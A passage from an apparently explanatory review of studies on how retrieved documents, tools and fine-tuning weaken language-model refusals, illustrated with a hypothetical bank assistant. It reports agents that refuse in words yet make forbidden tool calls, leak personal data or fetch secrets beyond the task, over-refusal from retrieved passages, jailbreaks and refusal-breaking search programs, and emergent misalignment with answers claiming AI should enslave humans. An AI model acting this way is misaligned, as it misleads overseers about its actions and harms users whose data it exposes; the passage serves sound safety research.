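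On-topic articles without the answer clearly raised harm in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Similarly, Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages raised the same model's score from 1.97 to 2.90, one of their largest effects, but had no reliable effect on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B, which are also in both studies. Pages that contain the harmful answer seem to be a risk for any of these models, while pages that only share the topic are a risk for some. The older Llama-3-8B is a partial exception, as it went from 0.3% to 7.9% with safe documents. However, that result came from different questions and judges, and some of the paragraphs labelled safe may have contained part of an answer.

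Qwen is also an exception to the rule that safety rankings carry over when documents are added. It was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents that were on topic or contained the answer.

### Why a harmless page might weaken refusal

One explanation is that adding a document changes the model's task to summarising sources, and refusal training may have included few harmful requests in that form. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation. An et al. and Yu et al. both suggest something like this. It would explain why a single document has such a large effect, but on its own it doesn't explain why off-topic pages are harmless.

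Nawal and colleagues propose that a relevant page leads a model to use information it already has about the subject. In two Qwen models, they examined cases where a warning page had made replies more harmful. About 90% of the three-word sequences in those replies appeared nowhere on the page, so the models were not simply copying it.

The researchers also measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 83% without a page and 18% with the warning page. When they replaced the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but kept the warnings, the probability rose to 65%.

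Input length is a weaker candidate explanation, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that random articles made all five models safer than no articles. Part of that safety reflects the same problem as with Gemma, since a model will often decline on the grounds that the documents lack the information, but might answer if asked without them. The test of refusal probability has a similar flaw. It counts openings such as "I'm" and "Sorry", which can begin either a safety refusal or a statement that the documents lack the information.

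Nawal and colleagues avoided this difficulty in another test, where they had six models fetch an article about bicycles and then sent the harmful request without telling the models to use the article. Mean harmfulness was about 1.74, close to the 1.80 that the same models scored without retrieval. An irrelevant page seems to have little effect on refusal, which is good evidence that relevance matters.

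### Remedies and their costs

Developers cannot remove relevance, because it is also the reason they retrieve documents. Nawal and colleagues tested several other measures on their open models, using Llama-Guard-3-8B as the filter.

| Measure | Result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter each page before the model sees it | Flags 39% of pages that directly enable harm | Misses the rest, and also flags 19% of warning pages |
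| Replace the page with a 400-word summary | Rise in mean harmfulness shrinks from 0.92 to 0.58 | Needs another model call and loses detail |
| Supply only the five most relevant passages | Rise shrinks from 0.92 to 0.88 | Almost no protection |
| Filter the agent's reply | Harmful replies fall from 46.4% to 5.1% | False-positive rate of 21% to 25% |
| Fetch the page before the request arrives | Mean harmfulness falls from 2.66 to 2.44 | Developer must know which page to fetch |

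The hypothetical bank already supplies short passages. This fails because the search picks the passages closest to the harmful request, so it keeps the relevant part of the page and discards the rest.

Filtering the reply worked far better, but its false-positive rate was higher with retrieval than the 7% to 9% found without it. A bank that blocked a fifth of its harmless replies would soon get complaints from customers.

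The most effective check, and one of the simplest, was a filter that saw only the user's request. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests, compared with 86.1% when it also saw the page. Neither version flagged any of 488 harmless trivia questions, though questions from the bank's fraud victims would be a harder test. The danger of retrieval is therefore smaller than it may appear, since a bank with an ordinary guardrail filter in front of its model would have stopped nearly all of these requests before the search began.

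The filter works because the purpose of the requests is explicit. When Nawal and colleagues kept the same pages but asked only for a summary, the request filter flagged nothing, and the version that also checked the page flagged 35%.

Separating the steps unexpectedly improved accuracy. In a test with 94 trivia questions per model, accuracy averaged 68.5% when the model fetched and answered in one step and 85.0% when it fetched first. Five of six closed models also became less harmful, but DeepSeek-V3's rate of harmful replies rose from 23.1% to 32.7%. The method suits an assistant whose user pastes in a link, but not the bank's search, which can't run until the customer asks a question.

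It may also help to let the model decide whether to search. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch* that always adding search results was typically more harmful than letting the model choose. Optional search still carried a risk. In one test, their safest model gave harmful responses to 1.9% of requests on its own and to 11.2% as a search agent.

An and colleagues recommend safety training on tasks that involve documents, which would address the cause of the problem. They did not test this training, and a bank that uses a model through an API would have to rely on the provider to do it.

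### The effect on ordinary questions

These rates are all shares of harmful requests, which few of a bank's customers make. If one request in a thousand were harmful, adding the documents would raise Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers from about 0.3 to about 9 per 100,000 requests. The other 99,900 requests would be about fees, cards and transfers, and retrieval helps a great deal with those.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models on a set of harmless factual questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% with a document containing the answer. When the useful evidence was mixed with distracting material, accuracy was between 20% and 33%, so much of the benefit depends on the quality of the search. Yu and colleagues also found that answers were more accurate with retrieval, and they found no significant change in safety on 250 harmless requests.

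If wrong answers about fees are the main source of harm at the bank, giving the assistant the bank's documents could make it safer overall, even if it also becomes worse at refusing.

Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse too often. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) presents a benchmark for cases in which a model declines a harmless question because harmful passages were retrieved along with it. For example, a bank's assistant that retrieves fraud reports could refuse to tell a customer whether a text message is a scam.

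The measured rates also depend on which model judges the answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three automated judges on the same answers. On questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of the answers and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, so a bank that used only this judge would conclude that its system had almost no problem with fraud. When results were averaged over many answers, the three judges mostly agreed on which conditions were worse, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute figures.

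Most of the models in these experiments are small and open, and the closed ones date from 2023 to 2025. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They have asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

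## Experiments that add tools

Tools let a model's output act on other systems, whereas retrieved documents change what the model reads. Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant for another customer's transactions. A written refusal does little to protect that customer if the model has already called `get_transactions` for their account and emailed the result. Safety training and testing have focused on text, so a developer who adds tools needs to know whether a model that refuses a request in words also refuses to carry it out with tools.

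An early experiment suggested that models' refusals in chat often do not carry over when they work as agents. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, gave eight models 100 harmful requests, first as chatbots and then as agents operating a web browser. For example, where the chat request was for an email that tricks someone into revealing their social security number, the browser version included an address to send it to. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% in the browser. Agents built on the other seven models attempted between 10% and 67%, with Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus at the low end.

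Kumar and colleagues found that models refused less reliably when they worked as full browser agents, with page contents and a history of their own actions in the input. When the models were given only dummy tools for things like sending email, they refused about as reliably as in chat. Putting a 25,000-token web page before the chat request also made little difference, except with Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that providers had included tool calls in safety training but not long browser-agent sessions.

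In the logs, agents also apologised and then continued with the task. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-mini refused three times to open a TikTok account with false details, then began filling in the name.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six of the most capable models as of February 2026. They simulated workplaces in finance, pharmaceuticals, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure, each with four or five imitation tools. In the harmful requests, the user asked for data they had no right to see. Five of the seven requests in each workplace used a jailbreak, wording meant to get a model to break its rules.

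The experiment used fixed rules to check every tool call and keyword patterns to detect a refusal in the final reply. The table shows the share of harmful runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call, under three versions of the system prompt. The safety reminder instructed the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the last version instructed it to call tools proactively.

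| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude's lead comes mostly from the 74% of its neutral-prompt runs in which it used no tools, because those runs automatically count as safe. The other 6 of its 80 points come from the 26% of runs with a tool call, so about 23% of those runs were safe. The same calculation puts all six models between 11% and 24%. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column has a similar cause, since it made fewer calls of every kind when the prompt encouraged them.

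Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the headline rates partly measure willingness to use tools. That is fair, but the adjusted figure leaves out runs without tool calls. This excludes many correct refusals, because a model that recognises a harmful request will often make no call. A better check, which some later experiments included, is whether the same model still uses its tools when a request is legitimate.

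The paper's main measure counts runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final reply. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of harmful runs and the other five models in 2% to 8%. GPT-5.2 did worst when the prompt encouraged tool use, attempting a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which it refused in words. Claude's figure under that prompt was 7%. With the safety reminder, the six models still had 219 runs that combined a refusal with an attempted forbidden call.

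These runs are less alarming than they sound. The tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may have fetched the records, recognized what they were and withheld them. The measure also excludes any run in which planted personal data appeared in the reply. A lookup that stays within the bank's own software is a smaller failure than a leak, but any email sent by a tool call would have gone out before the model refused in its final reply.

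Leaks were more common than runs in which a model refused but still made a forbidden call. With the neutral prompt, personal data reached the reply in 11% of Claude's harmful runs and in 42% to 57% of the other models' runs. The models simply complied in these cases, so a mismatch between what they said and what they did isn't needed to explain the leaks.

The simulation was also harsher than a well-built application. The imitation tools had no permission checks and returned everything they held, and in four of the six workplaces any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. In one infrastructure run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation and that it would not go along with it. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials anyway, because the tools had their own access controls. Those controls existed in that run and blocked the calls, but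 a bank that had relied on the model to do the checking would have had no other safeguard.

*The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026) also scores actions and refusals separately, and it too reports that a model with a high refusal rate can still make tool calls. Both studies examine words and actions only within agent runs, so neither shows what the same model would have done with the same request and no tools.

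### Moving a request from chat to action in steps

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took their requests from AgentHarm (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025), a public test of harmful tasks for agents that supplies the functions needed for each task. The original test scores both refusal and completion of the harmful task, but Cartagena and Teixeira point out that it does not report how often the two occur together.

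Rodríguez and colleagues kept the text of each request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Agent wording, no tools | 96.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, model told to answer in prose | 55.1% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
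| The same, but the system prompt also asks for tool calls | 39.5% | 64.2% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Tools visible, model told to act | 9.6% | 60.7% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Agent wording alone barely changed refusal rates. Refusal fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell again when the instructions told the model to act. In chat, the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B differed by less than one percentage point. When told to act, Gemma still refused 78% of the requests, while Llama refused fewer than 10%. Retrieved documents also produced a large gap between two models with nearly equal chat scores.

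A second model judged the answers in the two versions without tools, while software looked for calls to the relevant AgentHarm functions in the versions with tools. The scoring method therefore changes at the step where refusal first drops, and some of that drop may come from the change. The scoring stayed the same in the later steps. Between seeing the tools and being told to act, refusal fell another 30 to 45 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 7 to 9 for Gemma-4-12B.

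The last version is also a severe test, because it explicitly orders a tool call. Real system prompts for agents often encourage tool use, but a bank would not normally tell its agent to execute whatever the customer asks.

The drop from merely showing models the tools seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' findings. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites another experiment in which adding tools increased policy violations under identical prompts, so the newer result is not isolated. Kumar and colleagues mostly tested large commercial models from 2024, whose providers may have done more safety training with tool calls than the makers of small open models. The tools and scoring also differed, and nobody has run both designs on the same models.

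### When the chat model had already refused

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the requests that a model refuses in chat lead to an unsafe tool call once the model has tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, one of which put added pressure on the model. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it lacked a required approval or sent personal data to an outsider.

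Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so the measure is

$$\frac{\text{refused in chat and unsafe with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}} = \frac{150}{289} \approx 52\%.$$

The denominator contains only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model cannot score badly just because it seldom refuses there. The five models' scores ranged from 10% to 52%.

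The published rates can also be used to calculate how often each model made unsafe calls on requests it had not refused in chat. Qwen made unsafe calls on about 209 of the 384 requests, including about 59 (62%) of the 95 it had not refused in chat. The third column below gives this percentage for each model. The last two columns show the effect of the system prompt on the requests refused in chat.

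| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, not refused in chat | Unsafe call, refused in chat | Refused in chat, neutral prompt | Refused in chat, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 62% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 41% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 48% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 24% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

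A refusal in chat gives some indication of how a model will act with tools. Llama-3.1-70B was about half as likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat as on one it had not. For Qwen the difference was only ten percentage points, so its refusals in chat were a very weak sign of what it would do with tools.

Safety reminders helped every model, but Mistral barely improved, and Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused. Most of the gap was present without any jailbreak, though adding pressure to the request raised Qwen's overall figure from 52% to 66% and changed the other models' figures much less.

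Command R has the best score, partly because it seldom calls tools. It made a call on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Llama made calls on 83% of the harmless requests, but Command R did so on only 40%, too few for it to be of much use to the bank.

Gupta and colleagues did not completely isolate the effect of tools. Their chat requests never mentioned tools, while the versions with tools named specific ones, so the wording changed along with the tools. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, which is too few to explain the gap. The software recorded each call without executing it, and the models had no chance to notice a mistake and stop.

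### What changes inside the model

One possible explanation is that a model fails to recognise a harmful request when it arrives with tools attached. Researchers can test this on open models by looking at the numbers that the model computes before it writes its first word. At each layer of the network, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $x$. Take the average list for harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and the average for harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. The difference gives a direction,

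$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert},$$

and the product $x \cdot r$ is a score for how far a new request lies along it. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one such direction from chat models suppressed refusal, and that adding it made them refuse harmless requests. This is why researchers call it a refusal direction.

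Gupta and colleagues use "refusal direction" for the direction just defined. Rodríguez and colleagues call it the harm direction, and use "refusal direction" for the difference between harmful requests that a model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The two directions are similar in most of the models tested, though not identical.

Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from chat alone and used it to score requests that came with tools. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about whether a request is harmful is therefore still present when tools are attached.

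Adding tools raised the harm score at which the models refused. In chat, they refused requests with fairly low scores, but with tools they mostly complied until the score passed a much higher threshold. The gap between chat and tool use was widest for the requests with the lowest harm scores, so a bank should expect its assistant to miss borderline requests more often than blatant ones.

Refusals were also easier to break when models had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that each model had refused both in chat and with tools, then ran a program that alters the input step by step until the model complies. Within 40 steps, the program broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. For the two Gemma-4 models, it broke 20% and 25% of refusals with tools and none in chat.

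Gupta and colleagues found that the score along their direction fell in four of five models when tools were present. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the score was lower. To try to repair this, they reset the score to its value for the matching chat request and let the model continue.

The repair mostly failed. Qwen3-14B had made unsafe calls on about 150 of the 300 requests in this test, and restoring the score stopped about 36 of them. The model made no call in roughly 22 of those cases and a safe call in about 14. Of the calls that the repaired model still made, 89% were unsafe. The share of unsafe calls that the repair stopped ranged from 13% in Llama to 90% in Gemma, where nearly all the improvement came from the model making no call.

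Resetting one number is probably not enough, because refusal may depend on several directions, or on other layers and later words. Even in chat, removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, so it is not a simple switch for refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools moved the models' internal numbers about as far along randomly chosen directions as along the harm direction. A falling score may therefore be one small part of a general shift, and the repair leaves the rest in place.

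Raising the score above its chat value stopped more unsafe calls, but also stopped useful ones. In Mistral and Llama, an increase large enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests. A smaller increase cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without affecting its calls on harmless requests. The smaller increase might be worth using, but only a developer with the model's weights could apply it.

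Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models write replies and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the replies. They point to runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply but put the real social security numbers into a tool call. Rodríguez and colleagues found some evidence of a partial separation inside the models themselves. In seven models, switching off the neurons that contributed most to the harm score in one setting lowered that score more than switching off the neurons that contributed most in the other setting. They could not tell which stage of training produced the difference.

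Both teams that measured internal scores turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the models had little or no chance to write out their thinking before acting. Reasoning might narrow the gap, but the gap remained when Cartagena and Teixeira allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens.

### Training as a remedy

If a model's verbal refusals and its tool calls came from entirely separate processes, teaching it to refuse in words would not affect its tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins* on seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The only tool fetched a web page from a given address. Before any new training, the models called it for 8% to 90% of harmful requests, and for 95% to 100% of requests to summarise the same pages. So the models were already less likely to call the tool for harmful requests, in most cases by a wide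 margin.

A written refusal appeared in the same turn as 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests. The 79% for GPT-5.2 is not directly comparable because it was a share of refusals. Under the same prompt, about a third of GPT-5.2's forbidden calls also came with a written refusal.

Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so the researchers also judged the final answers. A developer who counted only tool calls would have picked Mistral-7B as the safest of the seven models, because it called the tool for only 8% of the harmful requests. But it gave harmful answers to 67% of those requests, mostly from its own knowledge.

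Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls, but harmful calls still fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo. All three models kept using the tool for at least 94% of the harmless requests. This is evidence against a complete separation between refusing in text and refusing to make harmful tool calls.

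The same recipe damaged the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B's use of the tool on harmless requests fell to 81%, two others stopped using the tool on such requests altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens. The researchers ran the recipe once per model and describe the result as a pilot. The harmless tests covered only page summaries, so even the three models on which the recipe succeeded might have become worse at other tasks.

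Cartagena and Teixeira propose training on the tool calls themselves, with people or fixed rules rating the agent's actions. Nawal and colleagues want this compared with training on refusals alone and with a mixture of both. Until someone publishes that comparison, it is hard to say how far training on tool use would close the gap. In the meantime, a bank can ask its provider for refusal rates measured with tools attached.

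### What the developer can do around the model

Safety instructions in the system prompt make models safer with tools, as they did with documents. The safety reminder raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points in the six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. In the page-fetching experiment, warnings in the system prompt, the tool's description or both cut the rate of harmful calls by an average of 14 percentage points. With both warnings, the models still made calls for 6% to 72% of the harmful requests.

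A developer can also have a model assess each planned call before it runs. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the instruction, the tool and the two together on nine points, such as how sensitive the data are and whether the action can be undone. The paper reports that this method made four models better at spotting risk when tested on 1,200 risky instructions built for the purpose. The method still missed some risks, especially those that arose only from combining the instruction and the tool, such as sending a medical report to a group of colleagues.

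Ordinary software can enforce firmer limits. In a third of their runs, Cartagena and Teixeira used their own open-source library to check each call against written rules and block forbidden ones. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. With the neutral prompt, leaks of personal data into replies fell by 6 points for Claude and by as much as 31 for GLM. The bank can set the same kind of limit by taking the account number from the customer's login. Rules that check one call at a time would still miss harm from a series of permitted calls.

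Such limits also catch mistakes on harmless requests. In the same experiment, 3.8% of 3,887 runs with a legitimate request produced a forbidden call. The rate was 1.8% with the neutral prompt and 7.7% when the prompt encouraged tool use. In one run with a forbidden call, the user asked DeepSeek only to check a logging setting. DeepSeek retrieved the setting and then requested the entire configuration, including the secrets stored there.

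Cartagena and Teixeira treat these runs as a measure of error in their scoring, but a bank would want to stop calls like DeepSeek's. If one request in a thousand is malicious, malicious requests can cause at most one run with a forbidden call per thousand requests, while legitimate requests would cause about 18 at the neutral prompt's rate. A bank's figure for legitimate requests should be lower, because the researchers chose ones that came close to the forbidden data. But an instruction to call tools proactively, which a developer might add to make the assistant more helpful, quadrupled the rate.

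## Experiments that train the model further on a developer's data

Unlike adding documents or tools, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, including those that make it refuse harmful requests. If a bank fine-tunes its assistant on old staff chats to improve its tone, the model may also become more willing to help with fraud, even if none of the chats mentions fraud.

Training changes the weights in many small steps. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the staff replies, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. In the simplest version, each step moves the weights by $\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. Let $g_{\text{refusal}}$ be the same kind of direction for refusing some harmful request. One step then changes the log-probability of that refusal by about

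$$\Delta \log P(\text{refusal}) \approx \eta \, (g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{refusal}}).$$

If the product is negative, the step makes a refusal less likely. Chats in which staff always help could easily have this effect.

A small amount of further training can damage a model's safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary safety training as shallow because it uses little data compared with the main training and often changes the weights only modestly, so later training can overwrite it. In the page-fetching experiment, 160 examples were enough to damage safety in four of the seven models.

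### Harmless data

The finding that harmless data can weaken refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, in one pass through the data. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies that received the worst score.

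| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (includes images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Openly harmful data did far more damage than harmless data. Training on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%. The common warning that a handful of examples can undo safety training is about openly harmful data, whereas the harmless datasets contained thousands of examples.

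Training on harmless data weakened safety more in some categories than in others. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, which is a particular concern for a bank. Higher learning rates and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend generally made the loss of safety worse, so keeping to the recommended settings is an easy precaution.

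Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may make a model less safe because the model forgets its safety training, or because training for helpfulness works against harmlessness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training process itself was the cause. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained it on its own answers. It became much less harmful than the same model trained on the original answers, and after one pass through its Dolly answers it was safer than before fine-tuning.

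This fits the mathematics. If the replies $y$ are random samples from the model's own distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)\big] = 0,$$

so at the start of training the steps cancel out on average. Replies that differ from what the model would have written do not cancel in this way, and the bank wants its staff's replies precisely because they differ.

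It is unclear whether Fraser and colleagues used instruction-tuned or base models. The paper describes the models as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions without "Instruct" in their names, the label Meta and Mistral use for their instruction-tuned models. If these were base models, some of the added harm may have come from learning to follow instructions rather than from losing refusals.

### Variation between training runs

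The same experiment shows how much chance can affect a safety result. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 saved versions of the models on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially for both models and both public collections, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 answers.

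The researchers also got different results when they tested the same version repeatedly, and the results generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned model produced a reprimand to the user in one run and racist abuse in another.

A single test therefore gives a rough figure for one version of a model. If the bank retrains its assistant every month, last month's result may not apply to the new version, even if the data have hardly changed. The bank should repeatedly test the exact version it plans to release. A remedy that appears to improve safety by three points in a single run may have had no effect.

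### Ordinary tasks

Alpaca and Dolly are used to teach a model to follow instructions in general, but many businesses want a model to do one job. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on each of four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Each run used 9,000 examples. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four tasks and three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows the rates with the paper's proposed repair method added.

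| Model | Before training | After training | After training, with SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Three of the five models are Qwen models, though the paper describes the five as model families. The Qwen models account for most of the average rise, and GLM barely changed. Training made the model less safe in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and slightly safer in the other three. The review task reduced safety the most. Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose from 28.6% to 53.3% after it learned to tell good reviews from bad ones.

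The high starting rates depend heavily on the judge. A different judge, applied to 2,400 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, counted 56 successful attacks (2.3%) before training and 80 (3.3%) afterwards. The two judges' rates differ more than tenfold, but under both, training raised the rate by roughly 35% to 45% in relative terms.

The last column needs more caution because Wang and colleagues tested their own method. It left task accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.1%, but they report no test of whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests. This matters for a model like GLM, whose rate fell to half its original level.

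### Models that someone else has already fine-tuned

The bank could also download a model that another organisation has trained for finance. The best evidence on such models comes from medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another patient's medication.

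The medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts, by 3.4 percentage points on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Seven of the 14 were safer. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

These results conflict less with the earlier experiments than they seem to. Most of the medical models derive from Llama, and the Llama models in the test violated the rules 81% of the time on average, so further training could remove few refusals. Still, a developer can't assume that a specialist model is safer or less safe than the general one.

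Testing with plain requests can also miss a weakness. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a published medical version of Llama-2 that refused all 100 plain harmful requests. A program that searches for text to defeat refusals still succeeded 31% of the time, though some of that weakness may have been present before the medical training. The researchers found so few standard safety tests for law and finance that they wrote their own, with 201 and 142 prompts respectively.

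It is hard to say how typical these models are. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 published derivatives of four small models, then usually chose three or four derivatives of each, favouring well-documented ones. The paper acknowledges that this is not a random sample.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the early experiments of 2023, concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

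Results from June 2025 are more encouraging. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two collections through OpenAI's service, and the fine-tuned model was less harmful on average than the original. The service's log recorded a check of about 13 minutes against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. The researchers could not tell whether this check, changes during training or filters applied afterwards reduced the harmfulness.

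When the fine-tuned model did comply, its answers could be worse than the original model's. For example, it produced a death threat about voting, while the original made no such threats. The evidence covers only one small model, so the bank should ask its provider what checks it runs on fine-tuned models.

### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments on harmless data, the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests less often. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have so far seen it mainly in models trained on bad examples of one narrow task.

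Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, extend work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

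Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way.
- Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't show the same broad misalignment.

The comparison with requested insecure code is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent the training examples imply. A model that learns to slip flaws into a user's code may be learning something more general about harming users.

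The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a bank that tests only refusals could approve such a model. The bank should also ask ordinary open-ended questions in the format its application uses, because GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to respond in a code-like format similar to the training data.

Other teams have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, at rates of up to 40%. A bank that trained a model on chats from a mis-selling scandal might risk the same effect. A few mistakes in otherwise good chats are probably not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, though that threshold may not hold for other data.

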